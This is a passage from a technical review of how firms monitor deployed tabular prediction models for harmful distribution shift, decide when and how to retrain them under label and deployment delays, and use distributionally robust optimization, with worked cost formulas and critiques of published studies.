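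Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use bounds that stay valid however often the firm checks them. They compute an upper bound on the model's old error rate from held-out old rows. As new outcomes arrive, they update a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. If the true average never exceeds the old error rate by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

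One way to build such a lower bound is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the model's next prediction will be wrong, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were 15%. If the rate is 15% or less, the gambler's wealth doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. If it reaches $40, the analyst can rule out an error rate of 15% or less at the 2.5% level. The lower bound is the smallest error rate that such bets have not ruled out. This version assumes a constant error rate in the new data, and Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound when the rate drifts.

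The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, because it is based on true outcomes. It requires a loss with a fixed maximum, which excludes log loss but allows the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Outcomes may arrive late, but the firm should wait until it knows them for a whole group of customers, because it learns that a customer has returned sooner than it learns that one has churned.

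Because the monitor tracks an average since the start, a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. If the error rate is 10% for 600 cases and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 600 cases to reach 15%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, where δ is the error level of each test. A 5% level guarantees an average of only 20 steps, so a firm that wants 1,000 needs a level of 0.1%.

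*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to unlabelled data. A second model predicts the first model's errors, and the method monitors the share of cases with a high predicted error. Its guarantee holds only if cases wrongly predicted to have a high error do not become more common, which nobody can check without outcomes. Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on income models trained in each US state and applied to other states and years. It detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Some of the shifts it missed may have been trivial, because the test counted any increase in error as harmful.

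Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang and Cai of earlier sections) combine sequential monitoring with audited outcomes in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. A second model supplies artificial labels for unaudited cases, and a few true labels from audited cases at each step correct the resulting estimate of the error rate. The monitor learns from past data how much weight to give the artificial labels. It limits false alarms however poor these labels are, as long as the audited and unaudited cases at each step come from the same distribution.

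The method was tested on image classification, question answering by a language model and a telecommunications task, but not on business tables. In the two main tests, each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. On images, the true error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor with only the true labels at about step 800, while a monitor without labels raised none. On question answering, the error passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the monitor with only the true labels at about step 530. The artificial labels therefore shortened the wait for an alarm by about 20% on images and 12% on question answering. These tests allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a firm that would respond to an alarm with expensive retraining.

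The saving could be smaller for tabular models. After a concept shift, a second model trained on the same old records would repeat many of the first model's mistakes, so its labels would be of little use for detecting the new errors. The artificial labels also widen the range of possible estimates, which loosens the bound. Zhang, Cai and colleagues show that these labels speed up detection only if they reduce the variance enough to offset the looser bound.

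### How many labels and how long a wait

Zhang, Cai and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of steps before an alarm if performance has been bad since monitoring began. With one true label per step and no artificial labels, it is

τ = ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v), where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

δ is the error level of the lower bound, Δ is how far the true error rate lies above the alarm threshold, v is the variance of a single error (p(1 − p) for an error rate p), and λ is a setting between 0 and 1.

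In this example, a model's old error rate is 15% and the tolerance is 5 points. Estimating the old rate from 1,000 held-out rows adds about 2.5 points for uncertainty, as in a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, so the alarm threshold is 22.5%. The table uses a δ of 2.5% and the best λ for each case. A firm would not know the best λ in advance, so the numbers are somewhat optimistic.

| New error rate | Labels before an alarm | Time at 100 labels a week |
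|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 2,400 | 24 weeks |
| 30% | about 340 | 3–4 weeks |
| 35% | about 145 | 1–2 weeks |

A few hundred randomly sampled outcomes are therefore enough to detect a doubling of the error rate, but not a moderate increase to just above the tolerance. Often the easiest improvement is to use more old rows, because the firm already knows their outcomes. With 10,000 old rows instead of 1,000, the uncertainty in the old error rate falls to about 0.8 percentage points, and detecting an error rate of 25% takes about 900 new labels instead of 2,400.

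The label delay adds to these times. A bank that can investigate a payment within two weeks might detect a rise to 30% in five or six weeks. A retailer that defines churn over a year can't speed up its outcomes by auditing customers, because nobody yet knows whether they will return. With a delay of thirteen months, the retailer would need more than a year to detect even a collapse, no matter how many customers it has. It could monitor an earlier outcome, such as whether customers buy again within 60 days, and learn from past customers how this relates to churn over a year. But a promotion that brings purchases forward could change that relation too, and the retailer would only find out after the year was over.

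## Retraining: data, timing and cost

Label delay limits retraining as well as monitoring. If a retailer defines churn over a year, the newest customers its model can learn from joined about thirteen months ago, even if it retrains tomorrow. Firms that learn outcomes sooner have more choice about how much old data to keep, how often to retrain, and whether to retrain on a schedule or when monitoring suggests a problem.

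### How far back the training data should go

The training window is the period from which a firm takes its training rows. A short window excludes outdated rows, but a model trained on few rows also fits the noise in them. For rare outcomes, the number of positive cases matters more than the number of rows. If a bank handles 10,000 payments a day and 0.1% are fraudulent, a 30-day window contains 300,000 payments but only 300 frauds. A window shorter than a year also leaves out part of the yearly cycle. Short windows make most sense after a concept shift, when old rows can mislead the model.

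Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues compared windows in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, using 1,093,587 transactions from BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted whether each transaction was accepted or refused. The researchers repeated the test on loans from the US lending platform LendingClub. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), averaged over seven retraining intervals. MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the outcome.

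| Most recent rows used | Bank transactions | LendingClub loans |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5723 | 0.2721 |
| 100,000 | 0.5804 | 0.2729 |
| 200,000 | 0.5849 | 0.2732 |
| 400,000 | 0.5857 | 0.2726 |
| All | 0.5841 | 0.2730 |

Simonetto and colleagues call training on all available data counterproductive, but it lowered performance by only 0.0016 on the bank's data and 0.0002 on the loans. The shortest window did more harm on the bank's data, lowering performance by 0.0134. They estimate that a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 of the bank's transactions.

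They also tested whether to retune the model's settings at every retraining. Tuning once, with validation data later than the training data, raised the bank's MCC from 0.5678 to 0.5887 when the model was retrained every 20,000 transactions. Retuning each time gave 0.5882. With the tuned settings, retraining every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000 raised the MCC by only 0.0045. In this test, which ignored delays, tuning once therefore helped more than retraining twenty times as often.

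### Incremental updates and recalibration

A full retraining fits a new model from scratch. An incremental update adjusts the existing model each time an outcome arrives. For a model with weights w, the update is

w ← w − η ∇L(w; x, y)

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss on the new case rises fastest and η is the step size. The influence of old rows fades gradually, so the firm has no window to choose, but η has a similar role. A large step adapts quickly and also reacts more to noise.

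Incremental updates suit linear models and neural networks better than boosted trees. A firm can add trees fitted to recent data, but the old trees still contribute to the predictions. Some firms, such as BGL BNP Paribas, don't let a model learn from live data without manual checks. If outcomes take a year to arrive, even daily updates only add year-old information.

Recalibration takes less work than retraining because it adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing their ranking. In Rahman and Tabassum's loan experiment, a model trained once had a mean calibration error of 0.035. Annual recalibration lowered this to 0.026, close to the 0.025 from annual retraining. Unlike retraining, however, recalibration did not improve AUROC, and it raised the volatility of performance to 0.042, compared with 0.032 for the model trained once.

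### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

A lender retrains on repayment records, which exist only for applicants it approved. If approvals depended only on recorded features, approved applicants are still representative of others with the same features, but the lender has no data on the types of applicant it always rejected.

The records can be misleading if loan officers also used information that is missing from the table. Suppose half of the applicants with a certain profile have secure jobs and default 5% of the time, and the other half default 25% of the time. The officers ask about jobs in an interview and approve only the secure half. The records then show a default rate of 5% for that profile. If the lender drops the interviews and relies on a model trained on these records, it will approve everyone with that profile, and 15% will default.

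Retraining can't correct a mistaken rejection, because the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. As the training window moves forward, the last approved members of a rejected group drop out of the data. A lender can avoid this by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If it approves 2% of them, each of those approved should get a weight of 50 in training. The lender will make some bad loans this way, and the estimates are noisy because a few applicants represent many.

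Actions based on a model can also change the outcomes themselves. Suppose a group of customers has a churn rate of 40% without vouchers, and the retailer spends more on vouchers when the predicted rate is higher. For every 10 points of predicted churn, the vouchers lower actual churn by 5 points. If the model predicts 40%, the vouchers lower churn to 20%. The retrained model then predicts 20%, so the retailer cuts its spending and churn rises to 30%. With further retraining, the model predicts 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and its predictions eventually settle at about 26.7%.

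Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, analyse this kind of feedback, which researchers call performativity. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges to a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. One condition is a limit on how strongly the data respond to changes in the model. In the voucher example, predictions would swing more widely with each retraining if 10 points of predicted churn lowered actual churn by more than 10 points.

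A stable model is not necessarily the most useful one. The 26.7% is the churn rate with vouchers. To learn which customers stay because of the vouchers, the retailer would need to withhold vouchers from a few customers chosen at random. Wang and colleagues tested their methods on simulated credit scoring, so their results do not show how strong the feedback is at real lenders.

### The best interval for a fixed schedule

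Suppose that a newly trained model causes no avoidable loss, and that its daily loss then grows by a dollars for each day of age. Retraining costs c dollars. If the firm retrains every T days, the losses between two retrainings add up to aT²/2, so the average daily cost is

C(T) = aT/2 + c/T

The derivative, a/2 − c/T², is zero at

T* = √(2c/a)

With c = $8,000 and a = $100, the best interval is √160, or about 12.6 days. The average cost is then about $1,265 a day, half from outdated predictions and half from retraining. Rough estimates of a and c are good enough because the cost changes slowly around this minimum. Doubling the interval raises the cost by 25%, and overestimating c by a factor of two raises it by only 6%. A firm can estimate a by comparing models of different ages with a new one on the same recent cases. The estimate of c should include the staff time for checking and approving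 the new model.

Now suppose that the newest training data are already d days old when the model goes live. Every day's loss is higher by ad, so

C(T) = ad + aT/2 + c/T

The new term does not contain T, so the best interval is still 12.6 days, but the delay can raise the total cost a great deal. At BGL BNP Paribas, outcomes take about 10 days to arrive and deployment takes another four weeks, so d is about 38 days. At $100 per day of age, the delay adds $3,800 a day, bringing the total to about $5,065 a day. Shortening deployment by one week would save $700 a day, more than the $632 a day spent on retraining.

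This calculation assumes that work on the next model can begin before the last one goes live. If it can't, a four-week deployment rules out any interval below 28 days, and the lowest possible cost is about $5,486 a day.

The formula also treats damage as growing smoothly. If the daily loss instead rises in sudden jumps of $6,000, at unpredictable times but every 60 days on average, the expected daily loss still grows by $100 per day of the model's age, so the best schedule is unchanged. But a firm that used a trigger, retraining only after each jump, would spend an average of $133 a day on retraining. Each day it took to notice a jump would add $100 to its average daily loss. Leaving aside the delay that both policies share, the trigger is cheaper than the schedule if it detects jumps within about 11 days and raises few false alarms. If damage grows smoothly and predictably, a trigger has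 no such advantage.

### Deciding again as new data arrive

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, propose deciding after each batch of data whether to retrain. Their algorithm, CARA, first estimates the model M's loss on a case q that needs a prediction, using a set D of cases with known outcomes:

ψ(q, D, M) = (1/|D|) Σ sim(q, x) × loss(M, x, y)

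The sum runs over the cases (x, y) in D, and sim(q, x) is larger the more similar x is to q, so errors on cases similar to q count most. For example, a property firm has little reason to retrain if studio flats have changed in price but customers only ask about mansions.

CARA computes the total for all current queries twice, once with the newest labelled data and once with the model's training data. The "staleness cost" is the first total minus the second. The firm must express the cost of retraining in the same unit, for instance by deciding that one retraining counts the same as 150 misclassified queries. One version of CARA retrains when the staleness cost exceeds a threshold, another when the sum of staleness costs since the last retraining exceeds a threshold, and a third at fixed intervals. CARA chooses the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past batches.

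The table shows how much each policy's total cost exceeded that of the best schedule chosen in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs. ADWIN, a common drift detector, compares the older and newer data in a recent window and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would plausibly produce.

| Prediction task | CARA, threshold | CARA, sum | CARA, interval | Never retrain | ADWIN |
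|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price, up or down | 8% | 40% | 64% | 17% | 286% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 5% | 141% | 86% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 28% | 38% | 189% | 74% |

CARA scores better partly because it minimises the same staleness cost that the table measures. On flight delays, ADWIN retrained less often than the threshold version (24 times, compared with about 28) and had a higher average accuracy (62% versus 60%), yet its measured cost was much further above the minimum. ADWIN was also more accurate on the other two tasks, although it retrained far more often there.

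Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes the task's difficulty stays constant. It may therefore recommend retraining when customers have simply become less predictable. Their own objective adds the cost of retraining to the model's actual error rates:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in all periods

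Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose retraining costs $8,000, a wrong prediction costs $20 and the firm makes 1,000 predictions a week. Then α is 0.4, and retraining saves money if it lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points for more than eight weeks.

To decide, the method forecasts the performance of models that do not exist yet:

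1. Train models on several past periods and measure each one's error rate in later periods.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and a summary of how the data have changed.
3. Use it to forecast a probability distribution for the error rates of the current model and of possible future ones.
4. Compare the total future cost of retraining now with that of keeping the model, allowing for later retrainings. Choose the option with the lower 95th percentile of cost.

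Their analysis also gives a quick check on whether retraining can be worthwhile. Let L be the most that training one period later can change the error rate in any test period. Replacing a model that is g periods old with a new one used for h periods can then lower the summed error rates by at most g × h × L. If periods are weeks and L is 1 percentage point, replacing a four-week-old model for the next eight weeks lowers the sum by at most 4 × 8 × 0.01 = 0.32. If α is 0.4, this reduction is too small to justify retraining.

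The results for electricity prices, which cover about eight periods per trial, show how much the best policy depends on the cost of retraining.

| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0.0 | 2.78 |
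| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |

ADWIN retrained once in both cases because it has no setting for cost. The forecasting method adapted to the cost, but when the cost was low it still retrained less than half the ideal number of times. Regol and colleagues say that it consistently outperformed existing methods on seven datasets. It had the lowest cost on six, though on one of these, a dataset of online reviews, it led by only 0.1293 to 0.1294. CARA did better on the seventh, flight delays. Their test also assumes that new models can be used immediately.

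### Schedules and triggers in 3,933 runs

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three retraining policies under a deployment delay and a limit on the number of retrainings. In each run, a linear classifier made predictions one at a time and received each true outcome immediately afterwards. It could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. A new model took between 11 and 520 steps to go live in the main tests, and no further retraining could start in the meantime. The policies were a fixed schedule, a trigger that fired when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a trigger that used ADWIN on the errors.

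Dasari used simulated streams of 10,000 cases, and streams of 50,000 cases built from LendingClub loans and from LUFlow, a dataset of computer-network traffic. Halfway through each stream, Dasari injected a concept shift that was abrupt, gradual, or recurring (the relation between inputs and outcome switched back and forth). The table shows accuracy after the shift began.

| Data | Incremental updates, no retraining | Frozen, schedule | Frozen, error trigger | Frozen, ADWIN | Frozen, no retraining |
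|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 77.4% | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| LUFlow | 96.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| LendingClub | 71.5% | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

For models that were updated incrementally, full retraining made almost no difference to accuracy. On the loan data, scheduled retraining lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Dasari attributes the drop to replacing a model that had learned from many cases with one trained on a small recent sample.

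Dasari concludes that the choice between incremental updates and a frozen model matters more than the retraining policy. That holds for the simulated and network data, but on the loan data a frozen model with scheduled retraining came within about one point of the incremental one. Dasari also says that frozen models differ by 15 to 55 points depending on the policy, but those figures mostly reflect the difference between retraining and never retraining. The three active policies differed by about 4 to 13 points on average.

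The ranking of policies depended on the type of shift. The following results are for frozen models on simulated data.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error trigger | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule's lead under abrupt and gradual shifts was statistically significant. The error trigger's lead over the schedule under recurring shifts was not.

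The error trigger failed because it used up its allowed retrainings before the shift. It fired when the error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%, compared with a normal rate of 23.8%. The standard error for 200 independent predictions is about 3 points, so chance alone would often push the rate over the threshold. With the shortest delay, this policy retrained an average of 11.7 times before the shift and never after it. The three limits on retrainings, 5, 10 and 20, also average 11.7, so the policy must have reached its limit before the shift in every run. Its accuracy after an abrupt shift was 49.3%, about the same as without retraining.

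A longer delay helped the error trigger, because no new retraining could start while another was under way. With the longest delay in the main tests, the trigger had an average of 4.2 retrainings left to use after the abrupt shift, and its accuracy rose to 71.7%. This was slightly better than the schedule, which averaged 70.3% and lost less than a point between the shortest and longest delays. A minimum gap between retrainings might therefore have removed most of the trigger's disadvantage.

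ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its allowance with frozen models and gradual shifts. During a gradual shift, errors rise so slowly that the older and newer parts of its window may never differ enough to raise an alarm. Dasari's accuracy measure does not account for the unused 70%, which would be a saving for a firm that pays $8,000 per retraining.

Scheduled retrainings could also be skipped. With an allowance of 20, retraining was due every 500 steps, but a new model could take 520 steps to go live, so every second retraining was skipped.

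These results do not measure how well triggers would work with suitable settings. Dasari calibrated the thresholds separately for each dataset, but only on abrupt shifts, and reports no separate calibration for frozen models. The normal error rate of 23.8% probably describes incrementally updated models, because it comes from 81 configurations, which is also the number of early runs per policy with incremental updates. Frozen models may normally make more errors. Chance also had a large effect, even with identical settings. In early runs that allowed five retrainings, the error trigger used all five before the shift on two simulated streams and all five after it on a third.

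The study is also limited because it is the work of one author and covers only a linear model whose outcomes arrive immediately. The injected shifts were drastic, and few firms are likely to see one as large as the shift in the network data, after which the frozen model was right only 28.7% of the time. Reversing all its predictions would have made it right 71.3% of the time.

### Schedules and triggers with a bank's delays

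Simonetto and colleagues used natural changes in the bank's transactions instead of injected ones, and applied the bank's actual delays. They tested periodic retraining and 15 drift detectors, and looked for policies that no other policy beat on both MCC and the number of retrainings.

With up to seven retrainings, a fixed schedule performed best. Between seven and 22, no method was clearly best. Above 22, detectors that monitor errors performed as well as a fixed schedule but needed fewer retrainings. One of them, HDDM-W, had a higher Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) with 32 retrainings than the best schedule had with 136.

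The comparison probably makes the detectors look better than they are. Simonetto and colleagues tuned the detectors on early data but picked the best policies using results from the full evaluation period, which a firm choosing in advance wouldn't have. They also had many detector settings to pick from, but only seven intervals for the schedule.

Without delays, the best policy had an MCC of 0.5909. With delays, a different detector was best, at 0.5871. Simonetto and colleagues report that ignoring delays overstated the benefit of retraining by up to 39.86%. These figures imply that, with delays, the best policy improved MCC by about 0.0095 over never retraining, less than half the gain from the initial tuning.

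The best detector settings also depended on how long deployment took. Ten settings of a detector called HDDM-A were among the best policies when deployment took four weeks, but none were when it took two. The four schedules among the best policies at four weeks were still among the best at two.

Long delays can make retraining useless. Simonetto and colleagues found that no retraining policy beat the original model on the electricity data under the bank's delays. With a total delay of 10 days, retraining helped only if the policy retrained at least 12 times. Lee's quarterly retraining of supply-chain models, described earlier, had similarly uncertain benefits.

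### Reports of large savings

Rahman and Tabassum propose a policy that retrains or recalibrates when the inputs have changed enough, taking past performance into account. Over nine years of loans it retrained once and recalibrated twice. They charge 5 units for a retraining and 1 for a recalibration, and report a total of 12 units, about 73% less than the 45 for annual retraining. (One retraining and two recalibrations cost 7 units. The other 5 are probably for the initial training.)

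The policy's mean AUROC was 0.641, so it kept only about 62% of the improvement that annual retraining made over the untouched model. Its volatility was lower than with annual retraining (0.029 versus 0.031), but the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. Rahman and Tabassum also chose its thresholds after trying 69 combinations on the same nine years. The data appear to be LendingClub loans, which ran for three or five years, so a real lender would not have known most of the outcomes in time for the next annual retraining.

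A trigger without labels promises larger savings still. Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, measures how far recent inputs have moved from a reference distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

D(p‖q) = average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over recent rows

Here p is the recent density of inputs and q is the reference density. The policy retrains when D is more than two standard deviations above its own moving average. The table compares the policy's log loss with that of retraining at every step.

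| Data | Loss, retraining every step | Loss, entropy trigger | Share of retrainings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15% |
| US stock-market fund | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeats | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

On three datasets, the trigger did about as well as scheduled retraining with far fewer retrainings. The stock-market result is no evidence that the trigger works, though, because both policies had a higher log loss than the 0.693 of a forecaster who always gives a 50% probability. On the heartbeat data, the trigger's loss was about two and a half times the schedule's. Shikhman attributes this to a change in the relation between features and diagnosis, which a trigger that monitors only the inputs can miss. The table also has no schedule with as few retrainings as the trigger, so retraining about once every 37 days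 might have worked just as well on the Wikipedia data.

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) did include such a schedule. Its policy uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from experience which action earns the highest reward in each situation. After each batch of 200 flights, the policy either updated a linear model that predicts delays or waited. The reward rose with the model's F1 score and fell with the time and number of updates.

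The bandit made about nine updates and had an F1 score of 0.207, compared with 0.172 for a schedule that updated every 10 batches. Valli V and Ji report that it also beat a schedule that updated at nearly the same rate, once every 64 batches, and needed 30.6% less computing time than that schedule. Both used the same update procedure, so the difference in time probably reflects how long individual updates happened to take.

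The bandit's higher F1 score doesn't show that it produced a better model. About 17.5% of flights were late, so predicting that every flight will be late gives an F1 score of 0.30. The bandit's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.506, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing and slightly below the frequent schedule's 0.509. When outcomes arrived 10 batches late, the bandit's F1 score rose from 0.206 to 0.223. If it had benefited from well-timed updates, its score should not have improved with older information.

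### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they count as a good policy, as well as in their data.

| Study | When outcomes arrive | How retrainings count | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasari | immediately | allowance of 5–20, no credit for unused ones | schedule, except for recurring shifts |
| Simonetto and colleagues | after about 10 days | fewer is better | schedule up to 7, error detectors above 22 |
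| Mahadevan and Mathioudakis | with each batch | each has a price | usually a threshold on staleness |
| Regol and colleagues | with each period | each has a price | usually performance forecasts |
| Rahman and Tabassum | before the next annual decision | 5 units each | trigger, for volatility and cost |
| Valli V and Ji | up to 10 batches late | each lowers the reward | bandit, for F1 score |

Dasari's preference for schedules seems to conflict with the Luxembourg results partly because the two studies allowed different numbers of retrainings. Dasari allowed at most 20. In that range, Simonetto and colleagues found either that schedules were best or that there was no clear winner, and error detectors had a clear advantage only with more retrainings. The Luxembourg detectors were also tuned over many settings, whereas normal variation often exceeded the threshold of Dasari's error trigger.

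Dasari's experiment set a hard limit on the number of retrainings, so each false alarm left the policy with one fewer. Except when the shift was recurring, the only lasting change came halfway through. At most firms, a false alarm costs money but does not prevent them from retraining next month. Dasari's test therefore penalises a policy that retrains too early more heavily than it would be penalised in practice.

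ADWIN retrained too often in Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's experiments and too rarely in Dasari's. The studies differed in their ADWIN settings and data, and also in the value of retraining. The effect of that value is clearest in Regol and colleagues' electricity results, where one retraining was too few when the cost of retraining was low and too many when it was high. Detecting a change in the errors is not enough to establish that a new model would be worth the cost of retraining.

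Results for incremental updates are also mixed. Dasari's linear model did well when it learned from every case. In a test by Valli V and Ji, a policy that made 169 updates had a lower F1 score than one that made eight (0.181 versus 0.229). But their classifier was close to random guessing, so these scores may mainly reflect how many flights it flagged as late.

Most reports of savings don't show whether the trigger led to retraining at good moments or simply to less retraining. Testing this requires comparing the trigger with a fixed schedule that has the same number of retrainings, using a model that predicts well enough for timing to matter. Rahman and Tabassum's policy retrained once in nine years after the initial training, so the natural comparison would be a single retraining at a date set in advance.

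## Training for worse conditions than the data show

Retraining helps only once a firm has outcomes from the new conditions. When outcomes take a year to arrive, as they did for the company with the "buy one, get two free" campaign, the firm has to keep using the old model on new customers in the meantime. Several types of methods try to prepare a model for this by changing how it is trained on the old data. Some minimise the loss under conditions worse than those in the data, others look for relations that held in several past datasets, and the simplest limit how closely the model fits the old data.

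### The worst case over a set of distributions

ERM minimises the average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over a set 𝒰 of distributions that the analyst considers plausible:

min_f max_{Q ∈ 𝒰} E_Q[L(f(X), Y)]

If 𝒰 contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. Suppose a firm compares two models on four equally common types of customer.

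| Loss | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Average | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.625 |

ERM selects A, while DRO selects B if its set of possible futures includes one in which only types 3 and 4 remain. If a share h of future customers belongs to these two harder types, split equally between them, A's loss is 0.15 + 0.70h and B's is 0.475 + 0.15h, so B has the lower loss once h exceeds about 59%. If h rises from 50% to only 55%, A is still the better model. Choosing B over A raises the loss by 0.05 if nothing changes and lowers it by 0.225 in the worst case.

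### Four kinds of set

Under conditional value at risk (CVaR), the weight of any row can rise to at most 1/α times its original value, where α is a fraction that the analyst chooses. The worst distribution then contains only the fraction α of rows with the highest losses. The last column of the table gives the result for α = ½.

A chi-squared set limits the total amount of reweighting instead. If wᵢ is the new weight of row i relative to its old one, and these ratios average 1, the set contains every weighting with

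(1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ

For small ρ, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus √(ρ × variance of the losses), so this kind of DRO penalises models whose losses vary a lot. The variance is 0.275 for A and 0.009 for B, and B has the lower worst case once ρ exceeds about 0.013. At that ρ, type 4 makes up 30% of customers in A's worst-case distribution, up from 25%. The two harder types together make up 54%, less than the 59% above, because most of the extra weight goes to A's worst type.

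CVaR and chi-squared sets contain only reweightings of the existing rows. A Wasserstein set also contains distributions with new rows, made by moving existing rows a limited distance. For a linear score w·x, moving a customer's features by a distance ε changes the score by at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Training against such moves therefore favours small weights. The distance depends on how the analyst scales the columns, and some moves produce impossible rows, such as a customer with 2.4 orders.

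Group DRO trains a model for the worst possible mixture of groups that the analyst has identified, such as regions or customer segments. That mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss, so the method minimises that group's loss. In practice, training alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and updating the model on the weighted rows.

Firms often don't know which groups will matter. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) estimates them by clustering. The method starts from a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that predicts from labelled example rows. It clusters the network's internal representations of the training rows separately for each outcome, then applies Group DRO to the clusters. Training changes only 8,320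 parameters, about 0.016% of the model, which affect the attention weight each example row gets in a prediction.

In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, two groups each made up 45% of the training data and two others 5% each, while all four were equally common in the test data. Before the adjustment, the network was about 66% accurate on average across groups but only about 31% accurate on the worst one. For a test row from a small group, it typically gave 23% of its attention to examples from that group, and the adjustment raised this to 56%. They report that their method also raised worst-group accuracy on five tabular benchmarks. Their simulation suits Group DRO well because only the groups' sizes changed.

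A CVaR or chi-squared set gives more weight to rows with high loss. Some of these rows may resemble future customers, but others may have outcomes that are inherently hard to predict or were recorded wrongly. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) tests a DRO method on 11 tabular datasets and labels the kind of heterogeneity in most of them. Only one, Ecom Offers from TabReD, is labeled "extreme shift". Labels for the others include noisy data, class imbalance and heavy-tailed outcomes.

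### How large the set should be

The size of the set determines how much average performance the firm gives up for protection. If the set allows any relation between features and outcome, the best a model can do is predict 50% for every customer. This guarantees a log loss of 0.693, but the predictions are useless. If the set is tiny, DRO learns nearly the same model as ERM. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary by Duan and colleagues, compares this tradeoff to paying an insurance premium.

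The commentary recommends leave-one-domain-out cross-validation because future data are not available for tuning. A domain is a part of the training data with its own distribution, such as a region or a period. The analyst holds out each domain in turn, trains on the others with several set sizes, and chooses the size that does best on the held-out domains. This prepares the model only for shifts about as large as those between past domains. For the churn model, every available period came from before the campaign, so this method could not test set sizes on data from after it.

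The commentary also mentions a heuristic of training models for several set sizes and using the one with the highest confidence for each new case. This seems risky because a severe shift can raise a model's confidence, as it did for some of the supply-chain models.

### Concept shifts that reweighting can represent

Because rows contain outcomes as well as features, reweighting them can change P(Y|X). Suppose a segment has 100 customers, of whom 30 churned. Doubling the churners' weights and lowering the others' to 0.57 keeps the segment the same size and raises its churn rate to 60%. A CVaR set with α = ½ allows this change because it caps weights at 2. Raising the churn rate to 70% at the same segment size would require a weight of 2.33 for each churner, so the set allows that rate only if the segment shrinks.

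In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) show that choosing which real rows to include can even reverse the apparent relation between a feature and the target. They fit a linear model to half of a dataset and score each row by how far it would push one feature's coefficient in a chosen direction. They then build a training sample from the highest-scoring rows, adding more until the coefficient has strengthened, weakened or changed sign by the required amount. They produced about 15,500 biased training samples from 200 datasets.

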